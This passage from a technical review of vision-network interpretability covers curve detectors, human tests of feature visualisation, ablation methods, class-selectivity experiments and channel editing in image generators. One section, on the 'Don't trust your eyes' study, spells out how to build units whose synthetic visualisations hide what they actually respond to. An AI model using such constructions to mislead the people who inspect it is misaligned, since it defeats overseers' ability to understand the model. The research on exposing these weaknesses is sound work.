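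With drawings, the researchers could vary curves independently of clocks. Some simple drawn curves raised the channels' activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and changes in colour or lighting made little difference. Angles made of two straight lines activated the channels less, and the response grew as the corner became rounder, so the channels respond to curvature and not just to lines in the right orientation. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in a curve could alter the activation by several standard deviations.

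A tuning curve shows how a unit's response changes as one property of the image varies. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that activated one of the channels, its response weakened and the channel with the next orientation responded more strongly. This is good evidence that the channels detect rotated versions of the same thing. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses tuning curves for another family of channels, which respond where a finely patterned area meets a smooth one. These places are often object boundaries, but the channels also respond when there is no boundary, so they aren't boundary detectors.

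All of these tests depend on somebody thinking of the right images to show. Reading the weights gives a different kind of evidence, because it shows which signals can activate a channel. Each curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, through positive weights arranged along the shape of the curve. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of activation, although they couldn't explain many of the small weights. They also found that channels for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors, which suggests that the network uses the detectors' output as information about curves.

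Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built their own curve detectors by setting the weights of a small network by hand. Its responses to drawn curves approximated those of the original detectors. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, someone set around 50,000 parameters without looking at the original network. The copy was less robust to colours and textures, so the explanation of how the detectors work accounts for their response to shape better than for their ability to ignore other features.

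The evidence that these ten channels detect curves is strong, but a curve is a shape, not a semantic feature. *Zoom In* places curve detectors between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and detectors for things like ears and faces, which many researchers doubt. The boundary between shapes and semantic features isn't always clear. One channel in the next layer looked like a curve detector with confusing extra responses, until photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

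The single channels in this family do not cover every curve orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and found directions that respond to curves in some of the missing orientations. Another channel responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton presents these as early examples, not a systematic survey.

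### Can people predict what a channel will do?

If a synthetic image shows what causes a channel's response, people who have seen it should be able to predict how hiding part of a photograph changes that response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with channels from InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

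Most participants first saw nine reference images for the channel, and a control group saw none. Each group had 50 online workers, and two of the researchers also did the task in every condition:

| Reference images | Online workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Most activating photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Synthetic images and photographs | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the important patch | 66% | 70% |
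| None | 60% | 62% |

Online workers who saw synthetic images answered correctly 68% of the time, according to the paper's abstract. Guessing would give the correct answer half the time. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 36% of trials, compared with 20% for the control group. The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did. Two simple rules that use no reference images, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, gave the correct answer 63% of the time.

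This is good evidence against the idea that synthetic images give people special insight into causes. It is weaker evidence about the channels themselves, because a channel could respond to something quite specific that people fail to recognise in nine images. Participants did well on one channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were close to chance on many others. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they couldn't always cover exactly the part of the photograph that mattered. The experiment also sampled only two of the parallel branches in InceptionV1's layers, and the curve detectors are concentrated in another. Its results therefore don't contradict the curve study, but they suggest that the curve detectors are easier to understand than a typical channel.

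### More networks and harder questions

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether newer networks have channels that are easier to understand, as they might if larger networks divide their features among more channels. They compared seven convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a network with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

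The task was easier than the 2021 one. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. When these reference images were photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

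The 80% accuracy depends on the choice of test photographs, which were the ones that activated the unit most and least in ImageNet. The researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply even when these came from the 99th percentile of activations, and participants given synthetic references performed close to chance on a harder version of the task. People could therefore recognise what a unit responds to most strongly without understanding how it behaves on other images.

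Human experiments are too expensive to cover whole networks, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses an existing model of how similar two images look to people. For each test photograph q, it calculates

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating references − average similarity to the weakly activating ones.

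Suppose the strongly activating test photograph has average similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, so its Δ is 0.3, and the other has 0.35 and 0.4, so its Δ is −0.05. The program chooses correctly because the strongly activating photograph has the higher Δ. It converts the difference between the two Δ values, 0.35, into a probability of being right and averages that probability over 20 tasks to get the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

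These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human results for single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimate is possible given the noise in the human data. The researchers also tested the scores by using them to pick units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people hadn't yet seen. The 236 new participants found the high-scoring units much easier than the low-scoring ones.

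The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet had the highest average score. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

But a unit can be easy to predict without encoding anything semantic, because the score measures whether the images that activate it look alike. A unit that responds to blue could score very well, while one that responds equally to white beds and dark bunk beds might score worse. An untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, and its units seemed to depend heavily on colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that simple detectors for colours and shapes form early and that more complex ones later replace them. If so, interpretability could be falling partly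 because units are becoming more semantic.

### Images that mislead

A synthetic image may also be unrepresentative of how a unit responds to photographs. In an extreme case, the two can have nothing to do with each other. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose synthetic image shows a doughnut. They combined an existing feather unit F and doughnut unit D with a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. One way to write the combination is

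A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a large constant. For a photograph, kE pushes the first term below zero, so ReLU removes it and A equals F. For a synthetic image, A equals D. Feature visualisation starts from noise, which the classifier recognises as synthetic, so the gradient always leads towards doughnuts.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made all 512 channels in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same synthetic image without changing the network's accuracy. This second method used extra units instead of a classifier. The units are inactive on photographs but become active on synthetic images, which usually produce much larger activations.

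Such a circuit is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, so the researchers also looked for a milder version of the problem in an unmodified InceptionV1. They made synthetic images for the output units, whose classes are known, and compared the activations from these images in each layer with those from photographs. On their scale, 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same class was close to 0 over the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

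Feature visualisation could be sound even if the similarity is below 1. Photographs of airplanes have similar activations partly because many contain sky, which a good synthetic image should leave out. But this doesn't explain why, even in layers that respond to parts of objects, a synthetic cat produces activations no more like a real cat's than a pizza does. The test is narrower, though, than the paper's conclusion that feature visualisation fails to explain how networks process photographs. It covers output units in one network, and a hidden channel has fewer layers before it in which the processing of synthetic images and photographs could diverge.

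Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images that activate a unit most and least don't, in general, determine how it responds to other images. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, guessing 5 for every image is never wrong by more than 5. No way of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, because another unit could have the same extremes and respond differently to the images in between. This holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler functions, such as those that only increase. The theorem concerns the worst case, and the human experiments suggest that trained networks are slightly more predictable than that.

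### Replies and newer methods

The two sides disagree less about practice than these results might suggest. *Feature Visualization* said in 2017 that the method would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself, and *Curve Detectors* says that there is no substitute for looking at how a unit responds to real images. The project page for the 2021 experiment says that feature visualisations undoubtedly have an important place, and its acknowledgements thank Chris Olah, among others, for comments that stimulated the work. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore but not to confirm, and always alongside photographs. The curve study largely follows this advice, but calling a channel a wheel detector because of a synthetic image alone goes against it.

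To improve the images, *VITAL* (2025) uses real photographs as a guide. For an output unit, it adjusts a synthetic image until each channel has a similar spread of activations to that produced by 50 photographs of the class. It compares the values by rank, so they don't have to occur in the same places. For example, if a channel's values for the synthetic image are 1, 5 and 2, and the average sorted values for the photographs are 2, 3 and 9, the targets become 2, 9 and 3. For a hidden channel, the method uses the 50 image patches that activate it most, and gives more weight to activations relevant to the channel.

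VITAL's images are much more recognisable than those from MACO, an earlier method. For ResNet-50's output units, CLIP identified the class of 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of images from the best version of MACO, and 69% of real photographs. For 90 hidden units, the probability that a synthetic image activated the unit more strongly than a photograph from among the 50 that activated it most was 0.56 with VITAL and 0.26 with MACO.

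But images that look more like photographs aren't necessarily better explanations. VITAL would probably do well on the similarity test that Geirhos and colleagues propose, because it directly makes the activations resemble those of photographs. It also risks bringing back the correlations that feature visualisation was meant to remove. If the patches that most activate a linen channel show beds, the synthetic image may show a bed too, unless the relevance weights filter it out. The photographs used as guides clearly matter for output units. When the researchers corrupted some of them, the share of synthetic images that CLIP recognised fell to as little as 47%, although the network itself had not changed. Participants in VITAL's user studies had little confidence in their interpretations of the images for ResNet-50's hidden units.

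## Ablation and training experiments on selective units

A channel can match a labelled concept and have a recognisable synthetic image even if the network doesn't use its signal. To test whether it does, some researchers remove the signal and measure the damage. Others change the training to prevent selective channels from forming, then check whether the network still learns its task. The results have seemed contradictory, mostly because researchers measured different kinds of damage.

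### What to put in a channel's place

Later layers always expect some value from a channel, so removing a channel means replacing its map with one that carries no information about the photograph. Most studies use zeros. Others use the channel's mean over many images, or its map from another image chosen at random, which is called resampling. Suppose a bed channel has an activation of 10 on one photograph in ten and 0 on the rest, while a brightness channel varies between 4 and 6 on every photograph:

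| Replacement | Bed channel | Brightness channel |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 5 |
| Value on another image | 0 nine times in ten, otherwise 10 | Between 4 and 6 |

The bed channel is zero whenever an image has no bed, so zero is a normal input for later layers. The brightness channel, however, was never zero in training. If a later unit computes ReLU(bed − brightness + 5), and brightness is normally about 5, the unit's output stays close to the value of the bed channel. Setting the brightness channel to zero adds about 5 to that output, so the next layer receives a signal for every beach similar to the one it would normally receive for something like a bed. The network may then misclassify beaches as bedrooms, although the brightness channel carried no information about beds. Setting the channel to its mean instead would do almost no harm.

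In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call this kind of damage "spoofing", because the replacement value gives later layers false or contradictory information. They distinguish it from "deletion", the loss of information that the unit carried. To reduce spoofing, they replace a unit's output with the constant that harms the network least. They tested this in a small language model completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, using this constant did 11% as much damage as replacing the output with zero and 33% as much as replacing it with its mean, so most of the damage from zeros was spoofing.

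The choice between zero and the mean can matter much less in other networks. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the attention neurons in a vision transformer. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 48.7% when they replaced the activations with either zeros or means, and to 39.3% when they used activations from images of random pixels. Zero and the mean are nearly the same value for most of these neurons because their activations are centred on zero. After ReLU, however, a channel's mean is above zero unless the channel is never active.

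The mean isn't always a safer replacement value than zero for convolutional channels either. Setting the bed channel to its mean of 1 gives every photograph a faint bed signal that no real photograph produces. This may explain why Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that replacing activations with their means damaged convolutional networks more than replacing them with zeros. They therefore used zeros in all their other ablation experiments. But zeros suit selective channels better than channels that are active on every image, so using zeros can make unselective channels look more important than they are.

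Resampling uses values that really occur, but it can give a different answer from the mean. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation averages the activations, while resampling averages the effects. If a later unit computes ReLU(bed − 2), replacing the bed channel with its mean of 1 always gives 0. Resampling gives 8 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. Both methods also depend on the reference images because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, they delete only information that varies across those images. If the reference images were all bedrooms, the bed channel's mean might be 9, and the "ablated" channel would still signal a bed.

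### When another channel carries the same signal

Removing one channel may not affect the network's output because another channel detects the same feature. Suppose two bed channels each have an activation of 4 on a bedroom photograph, and the network answers "bedroom" whenever their sum exceeds 3. Removing either channel leaves a sum of 4, so the answer stays the same, but removing both changes it. A researcher who tested the channels one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Such duplicates are common. For example, Bau and colleagues found several channels that matched airplanes in one layer of VGG-16.

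The amount of duplication depends partly on training. Dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, makes a network less dependent on any one of them. Ghorbani and Zou trained a small face classifier with half of its filters switched off at each step. Removing almost half of the trained network's filters, starting with the least valuable, did little harm. Removing the 30 most valuable filters still made it fail completely, so even a highly redundant network can depend on a few units.

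### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network depends more on its selective units than on its other units. Their class selectivity index is the selectivity index described earlier, calculated for whichever class activates the unit most:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the mean activation for that class and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then removed units one at a time from three networks and measured the increase in the overall loss, which is the error score that training minimises.

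In a small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage caused by removing it. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed none. In a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, highly selective channels were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such units could be misleading.

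*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirmed that selectivity was a poor guide to importance when units from all layers were compared. Because typical selectivity differs greatly between layers, the study also removed growing groups of units within one layer. In this test, selectivity was associated with better classification performance in ReLU networks. Selective units may have looked more useful here because removing groups partly solves the problem of duplicate units.

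*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki et al., 2020) found a similar negative relationship in AlexNet and VGG-19 between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by deleting it. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the correlation was −0.43, and deleting some selective units reduced the overall loss. The relationship was also negative in most convolutional layers. The exceptions included the last convolutional layer of both networks, where Network Dissection finds the most object units in VGG-16.

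Kanda and colleagues then looked separately at 597 selective AlexNet units whose removal reduced the overall loss. Removing one of these units typically made the network worse at the category that the unit responded to most, and slightly better at the others. We can learn little from the improvement on the other 999 categories, because the researchers had chosen the units for their effect on the overall loss, which depends mostly on those categories. But the selection did not require performance on the unit's own category to fall, so that drop is evidence that the network was using these units, despite their effect on the overall loss.

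### Damage to single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied directly to Morcos and colleagues by measuring accuracy on each class. They took an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and removed a channel in the last convolutional layer whose most activating images showed beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

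These figures are compatible because every class had the same number of test photographs, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops:

| Scene classes | Drop per class (points) | Contribution to the overall drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Youth hostel | 23 | 23 / 365 ≈ 0.06 |
| Bedroom | 15 | 15 / 365 ≈ 0.04 |
| The other 363 | About 0.1 on average | About 0.1 |
| All 365 | 0.2 on average | 0.2 |

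The network recognised 46 fewer of the 200 youth hostel photographs and 30 fewer of the 200 bedroom photographs, a loss of 76 out of 73,000. Even if it went from recognising every bedroom to recognising none, its overall accuracy would fall by only 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether a channel is essential to a few classes.

Other channels showed the same pattern. Removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel channel lowered accuracy most for classes in which wheels are important. Removing a single channel from the scene classifier's last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for over half of the channels.

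With so many classes, the largest drop will look large even if the damage is random. Suppose removing a channel turns 2% of photographs from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. With 200 photographs per class, a class's accuracy would typically shift by about 1.4 points, and the largest drop among 365 classes would be about 4 points. The drops for beds and waterfalls are much too large for chance to explain. But the ImageNet test had only 50 photographs per class, and the largest drop among 1,000 classes would be about 9 points by chance, so a 10-point drop there would be weak evidence.

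Selective channels also tended to have larger worst-class drops, despite their smaller effects on overall accuracy. So Morcos and colleagues were right that selectivity doesn't predict overall damage, but wrong to suspect from this that selective units are unimportant. A channel's overlap with a labelled concept also predicted its worst-class drop, though less well than its class selectivity did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that channels for concepts contribute to many classes, as a bed channel would to bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels.

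They also tested whether what a channel responds to predicts *which* class its removal will damage most. They trained a simple classifier on the channels of three networks and tested it on two others, whose last convolutional layers have 512 channels in total. The classifier used each channel's overlap with labelled concepts and correctly predicted the most damaged class for 39% of the channels. Guessing would be right 0.3% of the time if all classes were equally likely. Two measures of the channel's preference for each class did almost as well, with two or three fewer correct predictions. So the concepts a channel matches are closely related to the classes for which the network uses it, but the result doesn't show that concepts predict the most damaged class better than class preferences do.

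These effects depend on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer, removing a channel reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class much less, and far fewer channels matched a concept. So a small drop in accuracy in one network doesn't mean that the same kind of channel is unimportant in another.

### How few channels a class needs

Removing one channel at a time underestimates a network's dependence on channels that duplicate one another, so Zhou and colleagues also removed groups. For each class, they repeatedly removed the channel whose loss reduced that class's accuracy most. Accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random channels had a negligible effect. But if researchers choose channels and measure the damage on the same photographs, they will overestimate the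 damage, because they will select some channels whose removal happened to hurt accuracy on those photographs.

Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2020 study by ranking channels on training images and measuring the damage on held-out images. They removed some of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier, and tested how well it distinguished ski resorts from all other scenes:

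| Channels set to zero | Balanced accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% |

Removing 20 channels made the network almost useless at recognising ski resorts but lowered its overall accuracy only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping those 20 channels and removing the other 492 preserved most of its ability to recognise ski resorts, with a balanced accuracy of 77.7%, while overall accuracy fell to 2.1%. Balanced accuracy counts false alarms, so the network couldn't have scored 77.7% by calling every photograph a ski resort. Melander and colleagues' preservation test on black widow spiders did not count false alarms.

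The pattern held across all 365 scene classes, each of which depended on a small part of the layer. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class reduced balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the 492 least important reduced it by only 3.6 points.

The ablation also harmed recognition of other scenes, so it doesn't show that each class has its own channels. An overall drop of 0.7 points adds up to about 256 points across 365 classes. If the intact network rarely mistook other scenes for ski resorts, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognised about 63% of ski resorts, so that class can account for at most 63 of those 256 points, and the rest must come from other scenes. Bau and colleagues likewise found that the channels that best matched concepts were important to many classes, and that channels important to one class or none matched concepts less well.

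The four channels whose removal most reduced accuracy on ski resorts had been labelled as responding to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers ranked the channels by this drop in accuracy, without using the labels, so the fit between the labels and the scene is better evidence of meaning than the size of the drop. Still, ski resorts contain many things, so quite a few other labels would have seemed to fit as well.

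Ghorbani and Zou found the same kind of dependence in Inception-v3, replacing filters with their means instead of zeros. They excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then searched the rest for filters important to a particular class. Removing the top 20 for carousels reduced accuracy on that class to 8%. For each of the four classes they illustrate, removing 40 filters greatly reduced the network's ability to recognise the class but left its overall performance intact. The class-specific damage is therefore not just a result of replacing channels with zeros.

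### Selective units that are barely active

Some selective units seem to matter very little, even to their own class. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the units in each layer by how much more strongly they responded to a given class than to other classes, and by how active they were on average. They divided each layer into 16 equal groups, from the least selective and least active to the most selective and most active. They then set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

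In AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, removing the group of units that was both highly selective and highly active did the most damage. Removing other selective groups usually had little effect. The effect also varied greatly between classes. Removing the most selective and active group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while "junco", a kind of bird, never fell more than 60 places in any layer.

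In a layer where the logit is a weighted sum, a channel with a tiny activation contributes little unless its weight is very large. The class selectivity index does not reflect activation size because it is a ratio. A channel that averages 6 for beds and 2 for everything else scores 0.5, and so does one that averages 0.06 and 0.02. Hayne and colleagues suggest that studies based on selectivity alone found weak relationships because they averaged over units with strong and weak effects.

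They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only one group's activations, to identify each class. The probes did best with groups strongly selective for or against the class, including groups that the network could lose with little effect. A set of channels can therefore contain information about beds that the network barely uses.

The damage score covers only images of the class in question, so a group of units important to every class would score as highly as one important only to bookcases. The most active units in a layer are also the most likely to cause spoofing when set to zero. The study is therefore better evidence that selectivity alone is not enough to make units important than that selective, active units matter specifically to one class.

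### Training networks without class selectivity

Ablation tests a network that learned its task with the channel in place. It can't show whether the network could have learned to do without such channels from the start. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification error − α × mean class selectivity.

They calculated the index for every channel, averaged it within each convolutional layer and then averaged the layer means. If α is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so training reduces selectivity. For example, with α = −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. If α is positive, training encourages selectivity.

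These were the results for ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

| α | Mean class selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from α = 0 |

Reducing selectivity by more than a third improved the network, and accuracy fell only when selectivity dropped to about 0.10 or below. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength (α) tested, down to about 25% at α = 5. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that a follow-up study found less selective networks also coped better with naturally degraded images.

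Networks can classify images without class-selective channels because combinations of channels can do the same job. Suppose three channels have these mean activations:

| Class | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Beach | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Airport | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each channel has an index of (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33, but adding the first two channels and subtracting the third gives 2 for bedrooms and 0 for the other classes. If the penalty had only moved selectivity from single channels into combinations like this one, the network would still have been selective, but the indices of individual channels would not have shown it.

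Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved class selectivity from single channels into combinations of channels. They compared networks trained with and without the penalty using a measure that ignores linear recombinations of channels, and found that the networks still differed. They also searched each layer for the combination of channels with the highest class selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers of both networks, where it stayed about the same. In those layers, where object channels are most common, selectivity may therefore have moved into combinations.

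The index can also fall without loss of information. If a channel averages 6 for beds and 2 for other things, adding 10 to all its activations lowers the index from 0.5 to 4 / 28 ≈ 0.14. The next layer can subtract the 10, so a channel with low class selectivity may still distinguish beds from other things quite well.

These experiments show that highly class-selective channels are largely unnecessary for good accuracy, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. A network trained without a bed channel may learn to recognise bedrooms in another way, but a network that relies on its bed channel would still recognise them less accurately if that channel were removed.

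### Selectivity early in training

Networks develop many selective channels, which is puzzling if they don't need them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked ResNet-50 as it learned to classify ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three of the network's four main blocks, but stayed high in the last block.

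The researchers removed the most selective channels at different points in training. In the first three blocks, this generally did more damage early in training than later, though removing random channels did even more damage throughout. In the last block, removing selective channels did more damage than removing random ones throughout training and in the finished network. This fits the evidence from Zhou and Bau, whose examples come from the last convolutional layer.

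Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the first three blocks, using α = −20. The network performed significantly worse if the penalty applied from the start of training, but almost normally if it began after one to five epochs. They conclude that selectivity is critical early in training, and that the selective channels in these blocks of a trained network are left over from that period. They suggest that early layers first learn crude shortcuts to the answer, which later layers pass on.

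Another explanation is that such a strong penalty disrupts the start of training in general. A mean selectivity of 0.35 would add 7 to the loss, which is about the classification loss of a network guessing among 1,000 classes (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9). With α = −1, penalising selectivity from the beginning made little difference, and strongly encouraging selectivity in the first epochs was also harmful. The network could recover if the researchers removed the penalty after a few epochs, but recovery took more than 20 further epochs. The timing effect is clear, but the evidence that selectivity itself explains it is weaker.

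### A bed is not a class

Most of these studies measure selectivity for the classes the network has to tell apart. A semantic feature such as a wheel or a bed may appear in many classes or in only part of one. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure feature selectivity and that their results might not apply to it.

The difference can be large. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A perfect animal detector, with an activation of 6 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle, would average 30 / 9 ≈ 3.3 over the nine classes other than its top one. Its class selectivity would be (6 − 3.3) / (6 + 3.3) ≈ 0.29. A perfect wheel detector that responded equally to cars and trucks would score 0.8. In a scene classifier, a perfect detector of people would score 0 if people were equally common in every kind of scene.

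The index also depends on how many classes share a layer. *UnAct* (2026), which studies how to make a classifier forget a class, picks the channels in a network's last block that are most active for that class. It divides these channels' share of total activation for that class by their share for the other classes. This ratio fell from 4.38 to 3.19 to 2.54 as more classes shared the same 512 channels. A channel can therefore look less class-selective in a network with more classes even if it responds to something equally specific.

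So the finding that class selectivity is unnecessary doesn't show that networks can do without selectivity for beds or wheels. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita, who found that removing channels selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. But edges are not semantic features, so this doesn't settle the question either. A direct test would penalise selectivity for labelled objects within each class, for example by discouraging channels from distinguishing hotel rooms where the bed is visible from those where it isn't.

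Even with this distinction, some claims about object channels remain doubtful. A penalty on class selectivity also penalizes a channel that detects beds, because beds appear much more often in images of bedrooms than of beaches. If networks can perform well under that penalty, they probably don't need a channel that responds strongly to beds and to almost nothing else.

### What damage can reveal about meaning

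The bed channel that Zhou and colleagues removed was important for recognising youth hostels and bedrooms, but a channel that detects linen could be important for the same classes. Among the filters that Ghorbani and Zou found critical for recognising zebras, one responded to diagonal stripes. Removing it helps show that the network uses stripes to recognise zebras, but the resulting drop in zebra recognition doesn't mean that the filter detects zebras. Similarly, a channel that detects large white areas could be important for recognising ski resorts and also overlap with snow.

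*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructs an image from each channel and measures how much of the reconstruction's energy falls on the tail of one Birman cat. Removing channels with a larger share of their energy on the tail affected class predictions more, and ranking channels by this share in the one photograph also worked for other images of the class. This links the channels' importance to a part of the animal, but they could be responding to long fur rather than to tails.

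To distinguish a bed from its linen, a researcher can remove the channel and measure the "bedroom" logit for photographs in which the two appear separately:

| Photograph | If the channel signals beds | If the channel signals linen |
|---|---|---|
| Made bed | Logit falls | Logit falls |
| Bare bed frame | Logit falls | No change |
| Sheets on a washing line | No change | Logit falls |

The logit is more useful here than accuracy because a photograph of a washing line doesn't show a bedroom to begin with. The test examines both what activates the channel and whether the network uses it. A channel that responded to beds but didn't influence the logit would leave all three rows unchanged.

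Choosing a suitable replacement value can make an ablation test more precise. Li and Janson describe "counterfactual ablation", which replaces a unit's value with its value on a nearly identical input that lacks the relevant information. For a photograph of a bedroom, the researcher could edit out the bed frame and mattress, leave the linen in a heap on the floor, and substitute the channel's map from the edited photograph for the original map. If this lowered the logit about as much as setting the channel to zero, the bed would explain most of the channel's effect. If it didn't change the logit, the linen or something else in the room would be a better explanation. Li and Janson warn that suitable pairs of inputs can be hard to construct. A badly edited photograph could also introduce other differences.

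Ablation experiments also need a control for the size of the intervention. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) removes the part of a layer's activity that carries one quantity, measures how well a fixed decoder can still read another, and compares the damage with that from removing a subspace of the same size. The bed channel should be compared with other channels that are about as active on the same photographs, because removing a very active channel may do damage whatever it responds to. Zhou and colleagues removed rotated directions to test a further question, whether removing a single channel does more damage than removing a mixture of channels.

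The photographs from the original experiment could provide a first test. Removing the bed channel reduced the number of youth hostel photographs that the network classified correctly by 46. If nearly all of the newly misclassified photographs show beds, including bare bunks, and the network still recognises hostels where linen is visible but the beds are not, it was probably using the channel as a signal for beds.

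## Editing channels in image generators and game-playing agents

If removing a channel lowers a network's accuracy, the drop is consistent with many accounts of what the channel encoded. Editing the channel's activation is a harder test if the channel's label predicts exactly what will change. Suppose a researcher thinks that one channel in a network that generates pictures of rooms encodes beds. Raising the activation on the left side of the channel's map should add a bed on the left of the picture and change little else. A heap of white sheets, a blurred picture or a bed on the right would be evidence against the label. In a network that plays a game, the label might predict that the agent will walk to a particular square, and a wrong label would rarely predict the right square by chance.

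A successful edit shows only how later layers respond to a value the researcher chose, and the channel may never take that value on a real input.

### Trees and doors in an image generator

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. During training, a second network tries to tell the generated pictures from photographs, and the generator learns to make this harder. The generator's channels are active before the picture exists, so a channel whose activity matches where trees appear can't be detecting them. If it encodes trees, later layers draw trees where it is active.

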